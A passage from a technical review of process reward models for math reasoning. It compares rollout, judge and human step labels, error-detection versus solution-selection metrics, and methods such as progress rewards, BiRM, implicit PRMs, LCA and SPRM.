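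At the other extreme, a formal proof checker such as Lean gives an exact verdict. It can't overlook an error, because it accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from what the proof has already established. But it works only on formal language, so a person or a model must first translate the written solution. The verdict then applies to the translation, which may repair a mistake in the original or add a new one. Even with a perfect translation, the checker tests only whether each step is valid. A step can validly replace the goal with a stronger statement that is false, and the checker may then accept every later step although the proof can no longer succeed.

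## How do the trained models' errors differ by label source?

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three label sources by training PRMs from one base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, on different labels. They labeled 860,000 solutions with rollouts, then had a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, label the same solutions. For human labels they used PRM800K, which had 264,000 training samples after they removed overlaps with the test problems. They also trained a PRM on the 440,000 solutions that Wang and colleagues had labeled with rollouts for Math-Shepherd.

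The table gives each PRM's average F1 on ProcessBench and its average accuracy in best-of-8 selection on seven sets of mathematics and science problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct generated eight solutions to each problem, and the PRM selected the one with the highest product of step scores.

| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
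| Rollouts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, same solutions | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Human (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Excluding Math-Shepherd, the label sources rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors and worst at choosing solutions, and the reverse was true of the PRM trained on rollout labels.

But the differences in selection are small. The most common of the eight answers was right 66.2% of the time, which beats all four PRMs. About two thirds of the one-point gap between the rollout-trained and human-trained PRMs comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 university-level problems, where they were 13 problems apart. Using the minimum step score instead of the product raises the human-trained PRM to 65.6%, although another rule might also help the rollout-trained one. The Math-Shepherd labels, which also come from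 rollouts, gave the worst PRM on both tests, so rollout labels don't reliably make a PRM better at selection.

### Missed errors and false alarms

The gaps are much larger on ProcessBench, and the PRMs also fail in different ways. Each cell below gives the percentage of errors located, then the percentage of correct solutions passed.

| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
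|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 46.4 / 95.9 | 18.9 / 96.6 | 7.4 / 93.8 | 4.0 / 95.0 |
| Rollouts (860,000) | 62.3 / 91.2 | 35.2 / 71.9 | 12.7 / 41.3 | 12.1 / 54.4 |
| Judge | 44.0 / 99.0 | 33.5 / 94.8 | 24.7 / 97.1 | 22.3 / 95.4 |
| Human | 53.1 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 90.1 | 35.7 / 87.3 | 29.8 / 86.3 |

On GSM8K, where success and correctness nearly coincide, the PRM trained on the larger rollout dataset was the best of the four, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 68.2 for the PRM trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, the same rollout-trained PRM located only 12.7% of the errors and rejected 58.7% of the correct solutions. Both faults are consistent with its training labels, since completers repair some wrong steps and, on hard problems, fail after some correct ones.

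The judge-trained PRM seldom rejected correct work but missed most errors. The one trained on human labels located more errors on every part of the test, but it also raised somewhat more false alarms.

Of the 1,000 OlympiadBench solutions, the human-trained PRM gave exactly the right verdict on about 532, the judge-trained one on 492 and the PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labeled solutions on 224. A PRM that passed everything would have been right on 339. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels was right on about 367, far more than the one trained on the 860,000 solutions, but had a lower F1 (13.7 compared with 19.4). F1 is low when a PRM locates almost no errors, however many correct solutions it passes.

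Not all rollout-trained PRMs are prone to false alarms on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues tested several others on OlympiadBench, including two from the RLHFlow project that roughly follow Math-Shepherd's method.

| PRM trained on rollout labels | Errors located | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, 860,000 solutions | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Qwen base, the team's first and larger dataset | 13.2% | 28.0% |
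| Qwen base, Math-Shepherd data | 7.4% | 93.8% |
| Original Math-Shepherd PRM | 15.0% | 71.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 8.2% | 43.1% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 10.1% | 51.0% |

None of them located more than 15% of the errors, but the share of correct solutions they passed varied widely, from 28% to 94%. The Math-Shepherd data may cause fewer false alarms because its problems come only from GSM8K and MATH, where the completer had less trouble finishing solutions. The base model also matters, because the original Math-Shepherd PRM passed far fewer correct solutions than the Qwen model trained on the same data.

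More rollout data doesn't seem to fix either fault. The team's first dataset had about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, several times the 860,000 solutions in the comparison, but the PRM trained on it had almost the same F1, 40.2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that rollout labels still improve with scale, because their 860,000 solutions gave a better PRM than Math-Shepherd's 440,000. But the two datasets also differ in their problems, their completers and the models that wrote their solutions.

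The judge-trained PRM is even more lenient than its judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. On all four parts of ProcessBench, it located fewer errors than the judge did with eight votes, and passed more correct solutions. The PRM is a tenth of the judge's size and has to score each step without writing out its reasoning first, so subtle errors are probably the first ones it misses.

### Differences besides the labels

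Only the rollout and judge labels cover the same solutions, so only that comparison isolates the effect of the label source. Training on judge labels instead of rollout labels raised F1 by 6.4 points on average but lowered it by 13.1 points on GSM8K.

The human-labeled data also differs in covering only MATH problems and one policy's solutions, of which only 14.2% end correctly. A PRM trained mostly on incorrect solutions may learn to flag more steps, whoever supplied the labels. However, the human-trained PRM still did best on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which are harder than the MATH problems it was trained on.

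The sample counts aren't directly comparable either. PRM800K has about 75,000 solutions in its usual form, so the 264,000 samples can't all be separate complete solutions. Human labels may still have done best with the least data, but the table doesn't show by how much.

The judge is also a 2024 model that itself missed most errors on hard problems. The results reflect labels from a mediocre judge, and a better one might have changed how judge and human labels ranked.

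### Errors that leave the answer right

Best-of-8 selection and ProcessBench disagree partly because policies often reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions for ProcessBench. Among those with right answers, the reasoning was flawed in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The share rose with problem difficulty for every model that wrote solutions, and no model was much worse than the others.

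ProcessBench contains 521 of these flawed right-answer solutions. Averaged over its four parts, the Qwen PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of them, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 53.9% for a PRM trained on solutions where rollouts and a judge agreed. These averages give GSM8K's seven solutions as much weight as Omni-MATH's 259. Counting every solution equally changes the rates to 3.6%, 33.4% and 55.7%. The change is larger for Skywork-PRM-7B, another open PRM, which falls from 27.8% to 16.5% because it located four of the seven GSM8K errors.

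Low rates on these solutions could mean that a PRM is poor at finding errors in general. Every wrong-answer solution in ProcessBench is flawed, so the published figures also give the detection rate for errors that led to a wrong answer. The next table lists that rate first, then the rate for flawed right-answer solutions.

| Training labels | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd) | 21% / 10% | 8% / 4% | 5% / 1% |
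| Human (PRM800K) | 48% / 50% | 37% / 32% | 31% / 28% |
| Rollouts and judge agree | 68% / 68% | 58% / 48% | 55% / 56% |

The PRM trained on rollout labels was at most half as likely to locate an error when the solution still reached the right answer as when it reached a wrong one, while the final answer made little difference to the PRM trained on human labels. A PRM scores earlier steps without access to the final answer, so the errors themselves must differ. If a solution recovers from an error, completers often can too, and rollouts then label the step as good. If these errors were just subtler in general, the human-trained PRM should also have missed many more of them.

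This comparison uses the Math-Shepherd data because the team gives no matching breakdown for the PRM trained on 860,000 solutions. That PRM showed the same weakness. Its selection accuracy was the best of the three label sources, but it did poorly on flawed solutions with right answers.

### Why best-of-N rewards accepting flawed solutions

Best-of-N grading counts a solution as a success if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is flawed, so a PRM that correctly rejects such a solution can lose accuracy. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to each of 100 problems. On 60 problems, at least one solution is entirely sound. On another 20, two of the eight solutions reach the right answer, both through flawed reasoning. On the last 20, every answer is wrong.

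A PRM that checked steps perfectly would pick a sound solution on the first 60 problems. On the next 20, it would find all eight solutions to each problem flawed, choose roughly at random, and get the right answer on about five, for a total of 65. A model that ignored the reasoning but always recognized the right answer would score 80, which is 15 points higher even though it is worse at checking steps.

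A reward model can select solutions well but check steps poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured a best-of-8 accuracy of 68.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, and 69.3% for their own 72-billion-parameter PRM. On ProcessBench, where they had the ORM score each prefix separately, its F1 was 38.9 and the PRM's was 78.3. With 64 solutions per problem and a slightly different set of tests, the ORM selected better than the PRM, at 60.5% to 59.2%.

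*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used ten PRMs to pick the best of eight answers from the same policy on three test sets, averaging accuracy over three random seeds. All ten scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B reached 60.0% and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B reached 60.6%, although their F1 scores on ProcessBench are 26.6 and 73.5. A difference of less than a percentage point in best-of-8 accuracy is therefore very weak evidence of which PRM is better at checking steps.

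However, a PRM can be good at both checking steps and selecting solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained on about 1.5 million solutions that passed their consensus filter, had both the best F1 and the best selection accuracy of the PRMs its size in their main tests. It chose correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for choosing the most common answer. Finding real errors helps selection whenever a problem has both sound solutions and solutions with wrong answers, and hurts it only when the right answers come from flawed solutions.

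### The last step and the rule for combining scores

Some PRMs behave much like ORMs during selection. Zhang and colleagues looked at which step received the lowest score in each solution. It was the final step in over 40% of solutions for the original Math-Shepherd PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B and two EurusPRM models, which derive step scores from outcome labels. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 14% for a seven-step solution. The consensus-filtered PRMs had a much lower share than the other four. Under the minimum or product rule, the lowest score largely determines whether a solution is selected, so those four PRMs often select solutions by their stated answers.

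Zhang and colleagues attribute this to developers tuning PRMs for best-of-N accuracy. Rollout labels could produce the same pattern without such tuning. Once the solution has stated its answer, a rollout has little left to complete, so the label mostly records whether that answer is right. A PRM trained on these labels learns to act as an ORM at the last step.

That is also the argument for selecting by the last score alone. Here are invented success values for two solutions to the same hard problem:

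| Solution | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Wrong answer | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Ranking by the last score puts the right answer first, but ranking by the product or the minimum puts the wrong one first, because the right solution scored low when it was still far from finished. If the scores measured step correctness instead, a low score at step 1 would mean a likely error, which a later high score shouldn't cancel.

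The published results only partly support this. Each cell gives average best-of-8 accuracy using the last score, the product and the minimum, in that order.

| PRM and labels | 7B policy | 72B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen base, Math-Shepherd rollouts | 65.4 / 64.3 / 64.9 | 69.3 / 69.5 / 69.4 |
| Original Math-Shepherd PRM, rollouts | 64.1 / 64.2 / 64.5 | 68.0 / 68.1 / 68.0 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, rollouts | 63.9 / 64.2 / 63.4 | 66.6 / 69.4 / 67.5 |
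| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, rollouts | 63.1 / 64.9 / 63.5 | 67.5 / 69.3 / 67.8 |
| Qwen base, human labels | 64.7 / 64.9 / 65.6 | 68.6 / 69.4 / 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, consensus | 66.1 / 67.6 / 67.1 | 69.5 / 69.9 / 69.7 |

The last score was the worst rule for the PRMs trained on human or consensus-filtered labels, as expected from the argument. But it was the best rule for only one of the four rollout-trained PRMs in the table, and only with the smaller policy. Much of the last score's deficit comes from MMLU STEM, a multiple-choice test. On that test, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B chose correctly among the larger policy's responses 84.6% of the time with the product of the scores and 71.7% with the last score.

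*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* is another counterexample. Its PRM learns from a language model's judgments of step correctness, so the product of the step scores should work better than the last score. Across four policies, the last score was one point better for one and within 0.2 points of the product for the other three. Developers are better off testing the rules on their particular PRM than choosing a rule based on the label source.

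### Reasoning State Propagation

A newer comparison repeats the reversal with different data and models. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* introduced RSP, a PRM that learns from human step labels and final outcomes together. RSP estimates the probability that a prefix is valid, meaning that it contains no unresolved error. Each new step has a break probability αₜ, the chance that it spoils valid reasoning, and a repair probability βₜ, the chance that it fixes invalid reasoning. The probability that the prefix is valid after step t is then

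$$p_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,p_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(1-p_{t-1})$$

The reasoning starts out valid, so p₀ = 1. If a prefix is valid with probability 0.9 and the next step has a break probability of 0.05 and a repair probability of 0.6, the probability that the reasoning is valid after that step is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.915.

RSP learns from human labels at the steps that people marked. Outcome labels apply only to the value after the last step, and the training signal passes back through the formula to earlier steps. An earlier step can therefore count as invalid even when the final answer is right, because the solution may have gone wrong and then recovered.

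One baseline, OVM, uses outcomes more crudely, labeling every step with the solution's final outcome. This is like running one rollout from each prefix with the model that wrote the solution. Over many similar prefixes, OVM's score approaches the success value, so it measures the same quantity as a PRM trained on soft rollout labels.

All the PRMs in the table start from Qwen3-4B. The human labels are a random fifth of PRM800K, and the outcome labels come from a separate collection, AceMath-RM. Best-of-N accuracy is an average over six policies and five values of N, from 8 to 128. In beam search, the PRM picks the four best prefixes after each step and the policy continues only from those.

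| PRM | Labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Human | 69.1% | 56.6% | 56.6 |
| OVM | Outcome, copied to every step | 73.9% | 70.0% | 37.6 |
| RSP | Human only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| RSP | Outcome only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |
| RSP | Both | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |

OVM beat the ordinary human-trained PRM by 4.8 points in selection but trailed it by 19 points of F1. The selection gap is larger than in the 2025 comparison, but some of it may come from the test conditions. The experiment ranks every solution by its last score, which tends to disadvantage PRMs trained on human labels. The gap also falls to 2.5 points when one policy, a DeepSeek-R1 model, is excluded. Choosing among that model's solutions with the human-trained PRM gave 46.0% accuracy, below the 51.6% from sampling a single solution. Reasoning models often revise their work,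 while most solutions in PRM800K have no labels after the first error.

Of the two PRMs trained only on outcomes, RSP located errors far better than OVM, with an F1 of 56.2 compared with 37.6, and was about as good at selection. Copying the outcome to every step therefore seems to cause much of OVM's weakness at locating errors, since it labels a wrong step good whenever the solution recovers. The outcome labels are also cleaner than usual, because AceMath-RM's developers filtered out many doubtful solutions. RSP might lose some of its advantage if the data included more flawed solutions with right answers.

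The explanation that RSP tracks errors from step to step is less convincing. In the trained model, moving the previous prefix from certainly invalid to certainly valid typically raises the next value by only about 0.09, so RSP mostly scores each prefix afresh. The repair probability still helps a little, since F1 falls from 65.8 to 64.5 without it.

The paper also used the PRMs to train a policy, but only on problems where all of the policy's sampled solutions had failed the answer check. Average accuracy on six tests was 59.2% before training and 63.0% after training with the verifiable reward alone. Adding scores from the PRM trained on human labels lowered it to 59.0%, while adding OVM's scores gave 62.9% and adding RSP's gave 65.4%. A PRM with a higher F1 on ProcessBench didn't always produce a better policy.

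### Repeats with other labels and stronger judges

Other comparisons since 2025 cover only some of the label sources. Ding and colleagues compared PRMs built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the same sets of candidate solutions. The PRM trained on their cleaned rollout labels reached a best-of-8 accuracy of 70.1%, compared with 69.3% for human labels and 68.3% for Math-Shepherd's labels. It also had a slightly higher F1 on ProcessBench than the PRM trained on human labels, so both tests rank these two label sources in the same order.

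The two PRMs still make different kinds of error. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on cleaned rollouts located 44.2% of the errors, compared with 35.7% for the human-trained PRM, but it rejected more than half of the correct solutions. Overall, it judged about 454 of the 1,000 solutions correctly, and the human-trained PRM judged 532 correctly. Even after cleaning, the rollout-trained PRM missed more than half of the errors on both OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

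*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* compares human and judge labels while holding the PRM800K solutions and the 14-billion-parameter base model fixed. One PRM was trained on the human labels and the other on a language model's own estimates of where the first error lies. Their best-of-8 accuracies were 60.0% and 60.1%, respectively. The paper gives no ProcessBench score for the human-trained PRM, so the two can't be compared on how well they find errors.

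The PRM trained without human labels was also tested on ProcessBench, and its errors seem to differ from those of the judge-trained PRM from 2025. On OlympiadBench it located 35% of the errors but passed only 55% of the correct solutions. The language model behind it also rejected many correct solutions, passing only 46% when it scored solutions one at a time. The tendency to miss errors and pass nearly everything therefore comes from particular judges and how they are asked, not from judge labels in general.

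Much stronger judges have been available since early 2025. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports average F1 scores on ProcessBench of 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, both open reasoning models, while the judge in the three-source comparison scored 61.2. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with labels from a judge this strong. An August 2026 survey by Yang and colleagues still relies on the 2025 results for its claim that automatic step labels can lag behind human and judge labels.

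It is hard to predict how much a better judge would help. The PRM trained on judge labels alone scored 46.5, well below its judge. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 73.5, well above the same judge, after training on a larger dataset that kept only solutions where the judge and the rollouts agreed. The PRM trained on the smaller filtered dataset was only about as good as the judge-trained one. The amount of filtered data may therefore matter as much as the judge's accuracy, so a fair test of a better judge would have to keep that amount fixed.

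## Is eventual success a worse target than step correctness?

Anyone who judges rollout labels by how well they match human labels assumes that a PRM should measure step correctness. Zhang and colleagues defend that assumption and leave predicting eventual success to value models. They think PRMs trained on rollout labels are bad at finding errors partly because the training mixes the two tasks.

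In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) argue that if a PRM is meant to help a policy reach right answers, it should score each step by how much the step helps. A correct step may bring the policy no closer to the answer, and a policy may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds a solution. They were responding to earlier work by Uesato, Lightman and their colleagues, not to Zhang and colleagues, whose paper came out after the 2024 version of *Rewarding Progress*.

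Researchers still disagree, and two papers from May 2026 chose different targets. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* acknowledges that some PRMs behave like value functions, but defines its own scores as step correctness. Li and colleagues, in their work on learned reliability, chose success probability because a PRM used in search has to evaluate a prefix before its continuation exists.

### Progress as a third target

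Setlur and colleagues don't recommend rewarding the success value itself. They propose rewarding progress, the change in success value that a step causes:

$$A_\mu(\tau_i) = V_\mu(p,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_i) - V_\mu(p,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_{i-1})$$

Here μ is the prover policy, their name for the completer whose success they measure. The table compares three steps from three unfinished solutions, using invented success values.

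| Step | Correct? | Success value before | Success value after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: restates an equation that is nearly solved | Yes | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B: finds the substitution that unlocks a hard problem | Yes | 0.20 | 0.50 | +0.30 |
| C: splits a figure into two triangles but miscalculates one area | No | 0.40 | 0.60 | +0.20 |

Correctness ranks A and B equally and C last. Success value ranks them A, C, B, and progress ranks them B, C, A. Step A has a high success value only because of the steps before it, and progress excludes their contribution. But progress still rewards C, because splitting the figure was a good idea and the prover usually fixes the arithmetic.

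The difference matters in beam search, which can keep only a few prefixes. In an example from Setlur and colleagues, the search keeps two prefixes, which currently have success values of 0.60 and 0.30. The two next steps with the highest success values, 0.70 and 0.55, both continue the first prefix, although the second lowers its value from 0.60 to 0.55. A search guided by success value alone would keep both of these steps and drop the best continuation of the other prefix, which raises that prefix's value from 0.30 to 0.50.

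Setlur and colleagues therefore add the two quantities, scoring each step by

$$V_\pi(p,\tau_1,\dots,\tau_i) + \alpha\,A_\mu(\tau_i)$$

where π is the policy that writes the solution and α sets the weight of progress. If the policy is also the prover and α is 0.5, the step that reaches 0.50 scores 0.60, while the one that falls to 0.55 scores 0.525. The search then keeps a continuation of each prefix.

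### Why the choice of prover matters

In reinforcement learning, progress adds nothing if the policy is its own prover. Progress is then the policy's success value after a step minus its value before the step. The value before the step is the same for every possible next step, so subtracting it doesn't change the average update, and training pushes the policy in the same direction as a reward for the final answer alone.

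A prover that is too strong doesn't help either. Setlur and colleagues illustrate this with the equations 4x + 3y = 25 and 7x + 6y = 49. One possible step correctly starts to eliminate y, and another is the false claim that the equations imply 10x + 9y = 25. A very capable prover recovers from the false claim by starting again and finds x = 1, y = 7, so neither step changes its chance of success. A less capable prover continues from the false claim to a wrong answer, so its progress scores distinguish the two steps, unless it is so weak that it nearly always fails after either one.

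For small updates and exact progress values, Setlur and colleagues prove that the policy's average improvement is at least proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\mu(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A_\mu(s,a)\,A_\pi(s,a)\big]$$

where s is a prefix and a is a next step that the policy might write. The first term is large when the prover's progress varies widely across those steps. The second is negative when the prover and the policy disagree about which steps help. A good prover therefore separates the policy's steps clearly without ranking them too differently from the policy.

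One way to get such a prover is to let the policy make K attempts and keep the best. If the selector always picks a correct answer when there is one, a success value of V becomes 1 − (1 − V)^K. This is also the chance that K rollouts produce a hard label of 1, so both saturate as K grows. Suppose two possible next steps have success values of 0.10 and 0.30 under the policy.

| Prover | Worse step | Better step | Difference |
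|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 attempts | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 attempts | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a best-of-4 prover also worked better than a best-of-2 or best-of-32 prover. A prover can be weaker than the policy. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover guided the search better than a 27-billion-parameter one.

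### Search and training results

Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, then trained verifiers to predict success values, using 20 rollouts per prefix. Beam search guided by success value and progress was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than best-of-N selection with an ORM. They report a 1.5- to 5-fold saving in computation in the abstract and a 5- to 10-fold saving in the body of the paper.

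That comparison changes both the search method and the reward. A cleaner comparison keeps beam search and replaces only the combined score with the policy's success value. On the 9-billion-parameter policy, beam search with the combined score reached the same accuracy with about an eighth of the computation it needed with the success value.

In the reinforcement learning experiments, the reward combined progress with the correctness of the final answer. The 2-billion-parameter policy reached about 25.8% on MATH-500 and the 9-billion-parameter policy about 55.7%, both roughly six or seven points higher than with the final-answer reward alone. The smaller policy also matched the best accuracy from the final-answer reward alone in a sixth as many training iterations. The 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both policies.

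Setlur and colleagues tried to make the stronger 9-billion-parameter prover useful by discounting its success according to how many steps it still needed. It was still a worse prover for the small policy than the 2-billion-parameter model. The strong prover tended to ignore the policy's steps and start its own solution from scratch, so it needed about as many steps from a good prefix as from a bad one.

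These experiments used small models with responses of at most 512 tokens and measured only whether the final answers were right. Setlur and colleagues also leave open how the method should choose new provers as the policy improves.

### Predicting correctness and success together

A single model can predict both quantities. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built BiRM, a language model with two outputs. One learns step correctness from the verdicts of a judge, DeepSeek-V3. The other learns success values from rollouts. BiRM scores a prefix as

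$$f = g + \beta h$$

where g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the predicted success value and β sets its weight. Chen and colleagues took the idea from A*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to the estimated cost of the rest.

Of two single-output models tested on PRMBench, a test of error detection, the correctness model was better at detecting errors in early steps and the value model was better in later ones. This makes sense if a completer has more chance to recover from an early error than from a late one. BiRM did better than both at every stage.

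The next table gives average best-of-N accuracy on three mathematics tests, with N equal to 128, 256 and 512.

| Base model | Correctness PRM | Math-Shepherd (success) | BiRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 51.3% | 54.1% |

Eventual success and step correctness are almost tied when each is used alone, so success doesn't always beat correctness as a target for selecting solutions. Combining them helped more as the number of candidates grew. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, the correctness PRM's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.4% as the number of candidates rose from 128 to 512, while the accuracy of BiRM, which combines both targets, rose from 62.4% to 63.4%. A larger pool probably contains more wrong solutions that a PRM scores highly.

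BiRM also beat the correctness PRM in beam search, by 1.8 points on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B and by 3.8 points with Llama, when the search sampled 100 candidates. But Chen and colleagues didn't run beam search with a model that predicts only success values, so we can't tell whether search benefits from combining correctness with success values or from the success values alone.

### Success estimates without rollouts

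Other methods learn step scores from final answers without sampling continuations from each step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train an ORM whose score for a solution is the log ratio of two probabilities. One is the probability that the model being trained gives the solution, and the other comes from a frozen reference model. Training raises the score of solutions with right answers and lowers it for those with wrong ones. Because log probabilities add up along the text, the same ratio gives a score after each step:

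$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_t \mid p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_t \mid p)}$$

Here π_θ is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model and β is a scaling constant. Yuan and colleagues call the result an implicit PRM and use the change from q_{t−1} to q_t as the reward for each step.

They prove that q_t is a kind of average of the scores r that the model would give to the reference model's finished continuations:

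$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

An implicit PRM's value estimate approaches the average outcome reward over the reference model's completions when β is large, like a soft rollout label, and the maximum when β is small, like the any-success rule. It therefore estimates eventual success, and its step reward is a form of progress with the reference model as the prover.

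Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.05. If every right answer scored one point more than every wrong one, a prefix from which 10% of continuations succeed would score only 0.12 points below one from which all succeed, so the estimate would be close to the any-success end of the range.

The proof shows that the step scores are consistent with the model's scores for finished solutions, but it doesn't guarantee that either set of scores is accurate. The equation holds for any pair of language models, even before training, because it follows from how they assign probabilities to text.

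In best-of-N tests on MATH-500, the best implicit PRM averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for a rollout-trained PRM that used the same solutions. Another implicit PRM, trained with cross-entropy, reached 48.4% and used about 1/39 as much computation as the rollout-trained PRM. Further training on rollout step labels didn't improve the best implicit PRM. Yuan and colleagues caution that their step labels were noisy, so this result doesn't show that step labels are useless.

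Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, label steps using a language model's probabilities. They first collect right and wrong answers to a problem. After each step, they measure how far the most probable right answer leads the most probable wrong one. The step gets a good label if that lead is sufficiently larger than it was before any reasoning. These labels also track eventual success. Because the comparison is with the bare problem and not with the previous step, a useless step after a strong start can still get a good label. The method processed about a seventh as many tokens as OmegaPRM, but the paper tested it on choosing solutions, not on finding errors.

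### Recovering the first error from final answers

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tries to recover step correctness instead. Its method, LCA, assumes that a solution is wrong if and only if at least one of its prefixes contains an error. The PRM predicts an error probability p_t for each prefix and combines them into one prediction for the solution:

$$\hat{p} = \sum_t w_t\,p_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{p_t/T}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/T}}$$

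Training compares this prediction with whether the final answer was wrong. A lower temperature T gives the highest probabilities more weight. For prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, the combined prediction is 0.61 at T = 1 and 0.85 at T = 0.2.

LCA can learn where errors begin because correct openings appear in both right and wrong solutions. The PRM has to give these openings low error probabilities in the right solutions, so in the wrong ones the high probabilities must come later. Taking just the maximum would follow the assumption most directly, but when the team tried it, the PRM turned into an ORM. The last prefix contains the whole solution, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone.

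The next table compares methods that all used Math-Shepherd's solutions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model. One of them, PQM, from *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024), trains a PRM to rank steps by their probability of success, but it needs an estimate of where the first error is.

| Method | Target | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Success | 27.8 | 53.8% |
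| OmegaPRM | Success | 30.8 | 46.1% |
| Implicit PRM | Success | 32.5 | 49.6% |
| PQM | Ranking by success | 38.1 | 52.0% |
| LCA | Correctness | 40.2 | 55.2% |

Aiming at step correctness gave the best results on both tests, but on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench, LCA scored 19.9, below the implicit PRM's 25.1. The team also chose the temperature using ProcessBench's MATH part, so that part isn't an independent test. LCA also scored well below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues got from human labels with the same base model.

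Much of that gap may come from using the final answer as a substitute for correctness. In a separate experiment with PRM800K, the team labeled each solution as a whole by whether people had found an error in it. LCA performed nearly as well as a PRM trained on all the human step labels, although its labels didn't identify which step was wrong. Ordinary final-answer labels treat a solution with a right answer as free of errors even when it contains a false step, so LCA learns to accept that step.

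### Dividing credit among the steps

Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *SPRM*, argue that correctness doesn't determine how much credit a step deserves. A decisive transformation and a harmless restatement can both be correct, but only the transformation contributes much to the answer. The paper starts from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that pays each member of a group according to what the member adds, averaged over every order in which the members could join. Because the steps of a solution have only one sensible order, the Shapley value reduces to progress, the difference between the success values before and after a step.

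Bao and colleagues avoid computing that difference because small errors can reverse its sign. Suppose a step raises the success value from 0.50 to 0.55. If the first estimate is 0.04 too high and the second 0.04 too low, the step seems to lower it by 0.03. Instead, they train a small model v to predict the final outcome from numerical representations of the question and all the steps. The credit for step t is

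$$c_t = (x_t - b)\cdot\int_0^1 \frac{\partial v}{\partial x_t}\big(B + u(X-B)\big)\,du$$

Here x_t is the step, X is the whole solution, b is an empty step, and B is a solution made only of empty steps. As u goes from 0 to 1, the empty solution gradually turns into the real one, and the formula adds up how much each step changes the prediction along the way.

Bao and colleagues make the labels more stable with two further signals. They keep a credit label only if removing the step's representation changes the prediction in the same direction. They also check whether similar steps in other solutions led to correct answers more often than average. The final PRM learns to predict whether each signal is positive or negative, and averages the two predictions.

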